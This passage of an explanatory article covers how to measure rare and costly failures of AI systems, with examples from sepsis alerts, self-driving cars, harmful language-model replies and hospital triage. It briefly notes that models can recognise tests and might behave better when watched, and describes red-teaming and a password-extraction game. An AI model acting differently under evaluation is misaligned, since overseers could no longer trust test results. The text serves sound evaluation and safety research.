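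Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. It measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November 2026 rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with standings from around the start of that month, gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Because the rate excludes questions the model got right, a model that gets 60% of questions right and has a rate of 59% answers about 24% of all questions wrongly.

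In those standings, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54 to Fable's 46. The published figures imply that Fable answered 22% of questions wrong, while Carbon got about 58.6% right and 4.6% wrong. Other penalties would give the following scores.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
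|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 17 |

Fable would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.54 points. The table assumes that both models would give the same answers whatever the penalty, but a model told that it would lose 9 points for each error might decline more questions.

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer is too low for drug doses. But scoring zero for declining to answer makes sense only if the user can find the answer elsewhere, which may not be true in an emergency. Artificial Analysis (2026) does not use one fixed weighting itself. Its broader Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy and 5% to avoiding hallucinations.

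Developers can also build the penalty into training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models state their confidence with each answer and added a Brier score to the usual reward for being right, so that a model loses more for a confident error than for a hesitant one. They report that this improved both accuracy and the match between confidence and results.

### Who sets the weights

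The person who chooses t seldom bears the consequences of the errors. A missed case of sepsis harms the patient, while most of the work caused by false alarms falls on nurses. A hospital short of nurses may choose a higher t than its patients would. Net benefit also adds up gains and losses across people, so a system can score well even if it gives some patients needless antibiotics in order to treat others sooner. The harm from an error can also vary from case to case. Elkan points out that the cost of approving a fraudulent card payment depends on the amount, and a missed infection is more dangerous for a frail patient than for a strong one.

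Stating a ratio does not make it acceptable. Israeli officers described allowing 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and a cost-weighted metric given that ratio would have used it to rank targeting systems.

Many institutions will not state a ratio. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* says that the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a false alarm are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. But an evaluator only needs to know whether t falls within the range where a system is useful, and rough evidence can help narrow it down.

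*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay in sepsis treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Suppose a correct alert brings treatment forward by three hours for a patient with a 10% risk of dying. This lowers the risk by about 1 percentage point, so 100 correct alerts prevent one death. In the Michigan test, 100 correct alerts came with about 730 false ones. If each false alert takes a nurse 10 minutes, that is about 120 hours for each death prevented. If only the 183 alerts that Epic mentioned brought treatment forward, the figure rises to about 560 hours.

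These figures are rough, since the link between delay and death may not be entirely causal, and answering a false alarm takes a nurse away from other patients. Still, a hospital manager can probably say whether 560 hours of nursing is too much to prevent a death, even if they cannot say how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm.

Every metric contains a ratio, so refusing to choose one doesn't avoid the problem. Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and it ranks systems exactly as net benefit does at t = 50%. It ranks sending no alerts above using the Epic alert, which is the right ranking for a hospital that would not check three patients to find one case of sepsis. Hardly any doctor would defend that choice if it were stated openly.

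### When the expected loss is a guess

The method is weakest when a failure is extremely harmful and nobody knows how likely it is. Suppose each use of a system brings a benefit of 1 unit, and a catastrophe causes a loss of 10 million units. If a catastrophe happens once in a billion uses, the expected loss is 0.01 units per use and the system is clearly worthwhile. If it happens once in a million uses, the expected loss is 10 units per use, ten times the benefit. A test of a million uses without a catastrophe could not distinguish between these cases, because by the rule of three the rate could still be as high as 3 in a million. Showing that the rate is below the break-even point of 1 in 10 million would take 30 million uses without a catastrophe.

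Uncertainty about the cost compounds uncertainty about the probability. If the probability is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 and the cost by a factor of 100, the expected loss could vary by a factor of 100,000. A single figure from the middle of that range reflects the judgment of the person who chose it more than the system's risk. The evaluator should instead report the break-even probability and the highest probability that the test has not ruled out.

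If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise an alarm whenever the risk is above about one in a million. Checking whether predicted risks that small are correct would take millions of cases, so it may be simpler to have a person check every case than to rely on the software to pick out the safe ones.

### Heavy-tailed losses

Even if evaluators know how often accidents happen, the average loss can mislead them when a few accidents are far worse than the rest. Suppose 1 accident in 10 causes a loss of 10 units, 1 in 100 causes a loss of 100, and so on up to 1 in 10 million, which causes a loss of 10 million. All other accidents cause no loss. Each of the seven loss sizes adds 1 unit to the average (1/10 × 10, 1/100 × 100 and so on), so the true average is 7 units per accident.

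A record of 1,000 accidents would typically include about 100 that cost 10 units, 10 that cost 100 and one that cost 1,000, for an average of 3. About nine in ten such records would contain no accident costing 10,000 or more, although accidents that large account for more than half of the true average. A single accident costing a million would raise a record's average to about 1,000.

In a simple power law, the chance of a loss greater than x falls roughly in proportion to x^−α. If α = 1 and there is no largest possible loss, the true average is infinite, and the observed average tends to keep rising as more accidents occur. If α is above 1 but no more than 2, the average is finite but the variance is infinite. The usual standard error formula then fails, and most samples underestimate the average.

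The result also depends on the worst accident the evaluator thinks possible. If the same pattern continued up to a billion units instead of stopping at 10 million, the true average would rise from 7 to 9, but an evaluator could almost never detect the difference from a record of 1,000 accidents.

Heavy tails are less of a problem for a sepsis alert, where each error harms one patient, which limits the loss. They matter much more when a single flaw can affect a whole fleet of cars or put hundreds of wrong buildings on a target list. Averaging over only the worst cases would give such losses more weight, but evaluators would still have to find those cases first.

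## Searching for the worst failures and estimating how often they happen

To weigh a catastrophic failure properly, an evaluator has to know what can go wrong and how often it will. One test seldom shows both. A tester who puts a pedestrian in front of a simulated car in thick fog may learn within an hour that the car can kill someone, but not whether it would do so once a year or once a century. A year of ordinary driving gives a better idea of the rate but may include no thick fog.

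### How bad it can get

Worst-case evaluation scores a system by its largest loss over a stated set of cases. Because the result depends on a single case, some evaluators prefer conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean loss in the worst few per cent of cases. The table shows both measures for three versions of a car's software in the same 100 simulated scenarios, with losses in arbitrary units.

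| Version | Loss in each of the 95 mildest scenarios | Losses in the other five | Mean | CVaR (worst 5%) | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 2.45 | 30 | 30 |
| B | 0 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 100 | 1.80 | 36 | 100 |
| C | 2 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 50 | 2.60 | 14 | 50 |

Each version is best on one measure. B has the lowest mean loss because it does perfectly in ordinary scenarios, although it has the worst single accident. C has the lowest CVaR, and A has the lowest maximum loss. A company that can't accept any loss above 30 would have to choose A, even though A does badly in five scenarios and C does badly in only one.

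CVaR depends on the tail, so a small test estimates it badly. In the last section's example of heavy-tailed accidents, the mean of the worst 1% is about 589 units, but a typical record of 1,000 accidents would miss the largest losses and give an estimate of about 190.

Some systems respond differently to the same input, so evaluators also look at the worst of k attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 1% after 10 attempts and 63% after 1,000.

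Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this effect with 313 harmful requests and five fairly small language models. They first generated one reply to each request by choosing the model's most likely word at every step, then sampled 10,000 replies.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
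|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge labelled the 10,000 replies to each request. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful reply to 63% of requests. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests the judge's error rate was lower than that, at least on that model's replies, but people should still check a sample of the replies it flags.

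### Why a search finds failures but not their rate

A stress test puts a system in conditions that testers expect to be hard, such as fog, a failed sensor or a medical emergency with misleading symptoms. An adversarial search uses each result to choose the next test. If a simulated car stops 2 metres short of a pedestrian, the search makes the road a little wetter or the pedestrian a little faster, and keeps any change that brings the car closer to a crash. In red-teaming, people or programs play the part of an attacker.

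These methods find failures quickly because they test few easy cases, but like the ChatGPT Health study, they don't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use. If 200 of 1,000 scenarios chosen by a search end in a crash, that could mean one crash in 50,000 real trips or one in 50 million, depending on how common such scenarios are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about red-teaming, which can show where and how a model fails but not how likely the failure is.

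A search can also overstate or understate the risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that it can find failures too rare to occur in practice. It can also miss common failures, either by varying the wrong feature of the input or by stopping at a case only slightly worse than its neighbours.

Searching is most useful when failures cluster, because one repair may remove many of them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found strong clustering when they gave language models school maths problems whose names and numbers could be changed. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b-low came when the fraction 2/7 appeared. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite made 81% of its errors when an area was 35, because it kept getting 35 × 43 wrong.

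### Counting failures in ordinary use

The simplest way to estimate how often a model fails is to copy ordinary use and count the failures. OpenAI's simulated deployments do this by replaying real conversations with a new model. Models can often recognise stress tests, so one that behaves better when it detects a test could pass and then fail with users. Simulated deployments reduce this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the runs from every type of traditional test, but only 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for simulated conversations.

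The largest forecasting errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software environments, and less from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Copying the environment is harder for agents, because they act on files and websites that keep changing. The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original run and the code as it stood at the time. A detector shown one real and one simulated run then mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Without the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

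The rarer a failure is, the more trials it takes to estimate its rate by counting to the same relative precision. Estimating a rate p with a standard error of ε takes about p/ε² trials, so estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes 10 million. Statisticians have three main ways to estimate the rate with fewer trials.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests dangerous cases more often than they occur and then corrects for the difference.

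1. Choose a sampling plan under which failures are common.
2. Test the system on cases drawn from that plan.
3. Give each failure a weight of P/Q, where P is the probability of that case in real use and Q is its probability under the plan.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of cases tested, including those without a failure.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 trips includes a pedestrian crossing in fog. A car hits someone on 2% of those trips and on 1 in a million of the others, so its true rate is 0.001 × 0.02 + 0.999 × 0.000001, or about 21 crashes per million trips. A test of 10,000 ordinary simulated trips has an 81% chance of showing no crash. If the evaluator makes half of the 10,000 trips foggy crossings, about 100 will end in a crash. Each crash is weighted by the real share of foggy crossings divided by their share in the test, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000,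 or 20 per million. Seeing 100 crashes would take nearly 5 million ordinary trips.

The estimate is slightly low because the test is too short to show any crashes outside fog. The error could be much larger if the car also had an unknown fault that caused a crash on 1 in 10,000 clear trips. The true rate would then be about 120 per million, but there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no crash in the test's 5,000 clear trips. In that case, the evaluator would report 20 per million, with a margin of error of only about 20%, because the margin covers only chance variation among the failures that the plan produces and leaves out failures in cases that the plan neglects.

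Simulated driving suits this approach because nobody gets hurt. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) used an adaptive search that corrects for how it chooses cases. It estimated that OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI, failed once in 1,250 miles of simulated highway driving. The search needed about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods would. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a driving test that multiplies the probability of each predicted type of collision by 3,000 before reweighting the results.

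Both results depend on how realistic the simulated traffic is. The second study fitted its simulated drivers to records of American driving and gave each one a chance of briefly overlooking other cars, traffic lights or signs. The reweighted rate will leave out any other dangerous mistakes that real drivers make.

### Rare failures of language models

A language model can fail because of an unusual request or because of an unlucky reply to a common one. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of an unlucky reply by sampling from an altered copy of each model that gave harmful replies more often. They weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy, so a reply 1,000 times as likely from the copy counted as a thousandth of a failure.

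With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Overall, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. They checked their estimates against counts from 10,000 replies, but at a rate of 1 in 10,000, only one of those replies would be harmful on average. They also left out requests with a count of zero, so they had no direct check on much smaller estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion.

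The estimates varied enormously with wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful replies. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% under the worst rephrasing. A low estimate for one wording is poor evidence that the model handles the subject safely.

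Kim and colleagues varied the inputs instead. They wrote nine maths problems with about 100,000 variants each and began by sampling the variants evenly. Over ten rounds, they shifted the sampling towards names and numbers that had appeared in failures, while still including some ordinary variants, and then reweighted the results. This reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 156 for one model on one problem, and by a factor of less than 20 for every other combination of model and problem. Where errors were more common and more scattered, the method saved almost no runs.

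On one problem, three models were all more than 99.9% accurate, but their estimated failure rates were 0.0254%, 0.0328% and 0.0614%. The worst model failed 2.4 times as often as the best, a difference that a short test would have missed. "Five nines" reliability (99.999%) allows one failure in 100,000, and these models failed 25 to 61 times. Each answer was a majority vote over 16 attempts, which removes many random errors, so single answers would probably fail more often.

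Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They adjusted a model's internal weights to create the copy they sampled from. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, for which they had independent estimates of the true probability. Their models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models.

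Developers may also want to know whether safety training has made a failure rarer. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a model to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. A sample of 2,000 runs typically contained no failures from either the original or the trained model, so by the rule of three either could have had a failure rate of up to 0.15%. Showing directly that the training had helped took a few hundred thousand runs.

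Their more efficient method exaggerates the difference between the two models until the failure becomes common. It measures the failure rate there, estimates how fast the rate falls as the exaggeration is reduced, and also calculates a reweighted estimate from the same runs. With about 1,000 labelled runs, it could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. The method requires the probabilities that both models assign to every possible next word, which a developer has but an outside evaluator often does not.

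### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches a rare failure in stages. A car that hits a pedestrian must first come within 2 metres, then within 1 metre, so

P(crash) = P(within 2 m) × P(within 1 m, given within 2 m) × P(crash, given within 1 m)

The evaluator starts with 1,000 ordinary simulated trips and keeps those that come within 2 metres of a crash, say 100. It copies these with small random changes to produce 1,000 new trips that all come within 2 metres. It then counts how many come within 1 metre, copies those, and continues. If it takes six stages to reach a crash and 10% of trips pass each one, the estimated crash rate is 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million, from about 6,000 trips. Ordinary testing would need a million trips to produce one crash on average.

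If the 1,000 trips in each stage were independent, the estimate for each stage would have a standard error of about 9.5% of its value, and the product of all six would have a standard error of about 23%. The real error is usually larger because copies of the same trip resemble each other. Splitting also needs a score that gets steadily worse before a failure. Distance works for many collisions, but the rounding error that shut down a Pony.ai test car may have come with no gradual warning.

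Eshra and colleagues used splitting on models accessible only by sending prompts and reading replies. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced extremely long replies, which waste computing power. Defining a probability required a precise distribution of prompts, so they generated prompts by turning random numbers into strings of text. Real users do not write such prompts, so they present the results as reference measures for comparing models.

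*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to the numbers that language models compute internally as they process text. The models had only one, two or four layers. Earlier researchers had run about 4 billion random inputs through them to measure the true probabilities of the events, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Splitting's estimates were more scattered but less biased than those of its strongest rival. For the rarest events, importance sampling over input text often found no failures and so estimated their probability as zero.

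### Whether it is worse to guess too low or too high

The rival method in that comparison tended to overestimate, which could be an advantage. An overestimate might cause an unnecessary delay, while an underestimate might lead a company to release a dangerous system. The usual ways of scoring estimates hide the choice of how to weigh these two errors. The table gives the penalties for three wrong estimates, with the true rate as the unit.

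| Scoring rule | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.81 | 81 | 1 |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 6.7 | 1.4 | Infinite |
| Parulekar and Liu's rule, even-handed setting | 3.0 | 3.0 | Large but finite |

Squared error barely penalises an estimate of zero for a rare failure, though zero is the most dangerous answer if a catastrophe is possible. The Itakura–Saito loss, q/p − ln(q/p) − 1 for a true rate q and an estimate p, penalises low estimates more, but a single estimate of zero makes a method's average score infinite. Parulekar and Liu's rule avoids this and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's actual estimate gives the best expected score.

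Which method scored better depended on how underestimates were penalized. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, splitting scored better than the other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, the other method scored better. Someone deciding whether to release a system that could kill should probably prefer the other method's bias, but a team choosing which of 50 faults to fix first may want the less biased method.

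### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Importance sampling and splitting deliberately produce failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that producing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. Extrapolation can avoid this danger because it needs only a score for how close the system came to failing.

Jones and colleagues score each request by the probability p that a reply to it would show the unwanted behaviour. They transform each score to −ln(−ln p), take the ten highest and plot them against the logarithm of how rare they are. The points often lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to the number of requests expected after launch.

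Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. Such a test might produce no failures. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 4/6. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should therefore have a p of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 a p of about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%.

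Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all their test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were badly wrong. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed scores.

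They assumed that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. For most of the experiments, they used the probability of one particular harmful reply as a stand-in for all harmful replies, because sampling many replies to every request would have taken too much computation. Angell and colleagues' method could produce better scores.

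Even when test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, a test can miss a rare kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum studied a game in which a model must not reveal a password, and made 0.32% of the prompts far more effective than the rest at extracting it. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of including none of these, while a deployment of 891 has about a 94% chance of including at least one. If the test includes none, the line fitted to its results describes only the ordinary prompts. A better curve would not help if results on ordinary prompts carry no information about the others.

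Schwarzer and Niekum found a similar result with real prompts. They took conversations marked as toxic from a public collection and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, by a factor of about 60 in one example they chose to illustrate a large error.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. In the password game, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, making the typical error about 8 times smaller. Training the model only to keep the password secret cut the squared error by a factor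 of less than 6.

A model can also become more predictable by becoming reliably bad. When the researchers removed the safeguard blocking changes that would raise a risk score, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. With the safeguard, the risk fell about as much as under ordinary safety training.

The score covered only the first word of a reply, so a trained model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from each of several models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies and the trained one in none.

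The benefits were smaller elsewhere. In a simple navigation game, the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about as much as ordinary training did. The first attempts with real toxic prompts ruined the models' replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, reducing the total squared error by a factor of 3.2. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the largest models.

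### When the worst case is a poor guide

A worst-case result means little without a description of the cases searched. A car at 30 mph covers a metre in less than a tenth of a second, so no software can save a pedestrian who steps out a metre ahead. If the search includes this case, every car gets the same worst result. Limiting the search to crashes that a careful driver could avoid makes the result useful for comparing cars again, although people will disagree about which crashes those are.

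Adding test cases can raise the maximum severity found but never lower it, so a company that searches for a month is likely to report a worse result than an equally safe rival that searches for a day. A regulator that compares the two reports would reward the company that searched less, so it should run the same search on both systems.

Developers can also train a system to do better on its worst cases or its worst group. This can reduce average accuracy, though it need not, as the section on subgroups explained. The scan reader in the earlier example was right about 99% of ordinary patients and 60% of those with a rare tumour, who made up 2% of patients. Suppose new training makes it 95% accurate for both groups. Among 10,000 patients, errors on the rare tumour fall from 80 to 10, but errors on everyone else rise from 98 to 490. The change is worthwhile only if an error on a rare tumour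 is at least 5.6 times as bad as an error on another patient. That may well be true if most of the new errors are false alarms, but not if they are missed cancers.

### What the results can support in a decision to deploy

One severe failure found by a search can justify delaying a launch, even if nobody knows how often it happens. The company can then fix the fault, block the conditions that trigger it, or show that those conditions are rare enough to accept. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, because the testers may have looked in the wrong place. They can check their methods by planting known faults in a copy of the system and counting how many the search finds. If it misses half of them, the fact that it found no other faults should not reassure anyone. Even if it finds them all, it may still miss a kind of fault that nobody thought to plant.

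An estimated failure rate can support a launch if it would still be below the acceptable limit after allowing for the method's errors. In the last section's example, a system was worthwhile if it caused a catastrophe in fewer than 1 in 10 million uses. Suppose an evaluator estimates the rate at 1 in 100 million. If the method's estimates are usually within a factor of three of the real rate, the system is probably acceptable. If they can be 60 times too low, the real rate could be 6 in 10 million, and the estimate does not justify a launch. Evaluators can measure a method's typical error on failures common enough to count directly, as Reichherzer and colleagues did, but the error may be larger for rarer failures.

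The estimate also applies only to the kinds of input that the evaluator sampled or assumed. Williams and colleagues warn that even reweighted samples of old conversations would miss risks that appear only when a model gains new abilities. A new city, a new tool or a determined attacker can also create risks that earlier samples miss.

After a launch, the highest scores can serve as an early warning of failure. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking them in real time to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. If the shortest distance recorded between a car and a pedestrian shrinks faster than forecast as a fleet grows, the company can stop adding cars and look for the cause.

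## Choosing between the measures: one example worked through

In this invented example, a hospital group is choosing between two software systems that sort patients' messages into routine, urgent and emergency. Of every 100,000 messages, 90,000 are routine, 9,500 are urgent and 500 are emergencies. System A correctly sorts 97% of the routine messages, 95% of the urgent ones and 50% of the emergencies. System B correctly sorts 93%, 92% and 92%, respectively.

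| | Messages | A's errors | B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90,000 | 2,700 | 6,300 |
| Urgent | 9,500 | 475 | 760 |
| Emergency | 500 | 250 | 40 |
| All | 100,000 | 3,425 | 7,100 |

### Which system each measure favours

| Measure | A | B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 96.6% | 92.9% | A |
| Worst-group accuracy | 50% | 92% | B |
| Total cost if a missed emergency counts as 10 other errors | 5,675 | 7,460 | A |
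| Total cost if it counts as 50 other errors | 15,675 | 9,060 | B |
| Limit of 5% on missed emergencies | 50%, fails | 8%, fails | Neither |

A has the higher average because it makes 3,600 fewer mistakes on routine messages. Its 250 missed emergencies lower its accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

If a missed emergency counts as much as w other errors, A's weighted error total is 3,175 + 250w and B's is 7,060 + 40w. B's total is lower when w is above 3,885 / 210, or 18.5. Few people would think a missed heart attack less serious than 19 needless appointments, so by this measure the hospital should prefer B. Treating all other errors alike is crude, but a finer scale changes little here. Even if a mistake about an urgent message counted five times as much as one about a routine message, B would be better once a missed emergency counted as more than about 24 routine errors.

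The 5% limit resembles one in American trauma care, where surgeons have long aimed to keep the share of badly injured patients taken to the wrong kind of hospital below 5%. A system that sent all 100,000 patients to the emergency department would meet such a limit, because it would miss nobody. But the American Association for the Surgery of Trauma cites a study in which needless trauma alerts cost more than $130 million, and warns that a hospital with too many of them may be unable to treat patients properly. The hospital group therefore also needs to limit how many patients the software sends to emergency care unnecessarily.

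B's developer might meet the 5% limit by lowering the threshold for calling a message an emergency. Suppose B then catches 96% of emergencies but is right about only 88% of routine messages. It misses 20 emergencies instead of 40 and makes 4,500 more errors on routine messages, or 225 for each extra emergency caught. A hospital that insists on the limit is accepting that trade-off, even if no one has calculated it.

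A fixed limit also leaves out what happens if the hospital buys nothing. If its nurses currently miss 12% of emergencies, rejecting B because it misses 8% means 20 more missed emergencies per 100,000 messages. The limit is still useful as a target for the developer, but the hospital should compare B with its nurses before turning it down.

### What a test of 1,000 messages would reveal

So far the hospital has known the true error rates, but in practice it has to estimate them. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain about 900 routine ones, 95 urgent ones and 5 emergencies. This sample would be large enough to measure the average well. A's expected lead would be about 3.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.0, so A would almost certainly score better on the average.

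The same test would provide very little evidence of how well A and B catch emergencies. If it included exactly five, B would have a 34% chance of missing at least one, and A would have about a 10% chance of catching at least as many as B. Even if B caught all five, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity would run from 57% to 100%.

Published tests can include very few emergencies. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (2025) compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health advice service. Overall, 90% of the answers were correct, but only five of the test cases were emergencies. Both chatbots caught all five, while the symptom checker missed a case of acute glaucoma, for which it recommended a call with a nurse. The 95% confidence interval for four out of five is 38% to 96%, so the test can't show which of the three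 is safest in an emergency.

The hospital can do much better with the same 1,000 messages by deliberately including more emergencies, for instance from its archives.

| | Share of real messages | Messages in the test | A correct | B correct | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 300 | 291 | 279 | 3.0 |
| Urgent | 9.5% | 300 | 285 | 276 | 0.32 |
| Emergency | 0.5% | 400 | 200 | 368 | 0.0125 |

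With these typical results, the interval for B's miss rate is 5.7% to 11.1%, which shows that B fails the 5% limit. A random sample would need about 80,000 messages to include as many emergencies.

The raw scores are now 77.6% for A and 92.3% for B, but neither is an estimate of accuracy in ordinary use. To estimate that, the hospital applies the weights in the table, calculated as in importance sampling. This gives 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.095 × 0.95 + 0.005 × 0.50, or 96.6%, for A and 92.9% for B. The estimates are a little less precise than before because the test includes fewer routine messages. A's standard error rises from 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, which is a small loss compared with the benefit of testing 80 times as many emergencies.

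Readers can easily mistake a raw test score for accuracy across the whole patient population. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026) reports an accuracy of 89.11% for six models, but half of its 50 cases needed immediate emergency care. A rule that sent everyone to the emergency department would score 50% on that test but 0.5% on the hospital's messages.

Reweighting corrects only the mix of levels. If the archive's emergencies are all textbook cases, or all come from one hospital, the estimate for emergencies will still be wrong. Reusing cases is also a problem, as it was in the ChatGPT Health study. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, the chatbots missed the emergency in 23 of 415 trials, or 5.5%. If the trials were independent, the interval would be about 3.7% to 8.2%. The published interval is 1.8% to 15.9%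 because the trials repeated 28 emergency cases across 15 chatbots. The average miss rate could therefore be well under a 5% limit or about three times that limit.

### When the misses fall together

B's 40 misses may not be spread evenly across conditions. If they all occur among 50 patients with severe asthma attacks, B catches only 20% of those patients but catches every other emergency. If A misses half of each kind of emergency, its worst-group accuracy by condition is then 50%, compared with 20% for B, although no number in the first table has changed.

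B may still be the better purchase because its fault is easier to work around. The hospital could send every message that mentions asthma or breathlessness straight to a nurse. If that caught all 50 patients, B would miss no emergencies and meet the limit. The hospital could not do this for A because its misses have no pattern. The ChatGPT Health results looked more like B's, with most of the missed emergencies in the asthma scenario.

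The misses could also fall on one day. Suppose the 100,000 messages arrive over ten days, with 50 emergencies a day, and a faulty update on the seventh day makes B miss 40 of that day's 50. A test on one randomly chosen day has a 90% chance of showing no misses. A test on archived messages before the purchase can't find the fault, because the update doesn't exist yet. The remedy is to run known emergencies through the software after every update. If the fault makes B miss a random 80% of emergencies, the chance that B misses none of ten test cases is about 1 in 10 million.

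### A procedure for combining the measures

The example suggests an order of work for the hospital, most of which comes before any testing.

1. **Name the harm.** *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), a systematic review, found that the share of patients whom AI tools rated as less urgent than they were ranged from 2% to 17.2%. The lowest figure may partly reflect a narrower definition that counted only harmful errors. The denominator matters as well. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), a study of respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of all cases but in 8.0% of the 50 high-risk ones. It would pass a 5% limit on the first definition and fail on the second.

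2. **Choose the groups and limits before testing.** The hospital should list the conditions it fears most, set a limit on misses and another on needless emergency referrals, and write down what it will do if a system passes one and fails the other.

3. **Set the weights with the people who bear the harm.** Here that means patients and emergency staff, who don't have to agree on a number. If every answer is above 18.5, the choice between A and B is settled. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, included guidance on information about patients' preferences in its plans for fiscal 2026, so asking patients is not an exotic idea.

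4. **Size the sample from the limit.** To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 5% of emergencies, a test of 400 emergencies can include at most 12 misses. A system that really misses 2% would pass about 94% of the time. Each condition on the list needs enough cases of its own.

5. **Report the average beside the rest.** In the ChatGPT Health study, adding test results and examination findings raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9% in cases with one correct answer, as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports. Over the same change, the share of emergencies missed went from 46.9% to 56.2%. The second difference could easily be chance, but anyone who saw only the first would have assumed that emergencies had improved too.

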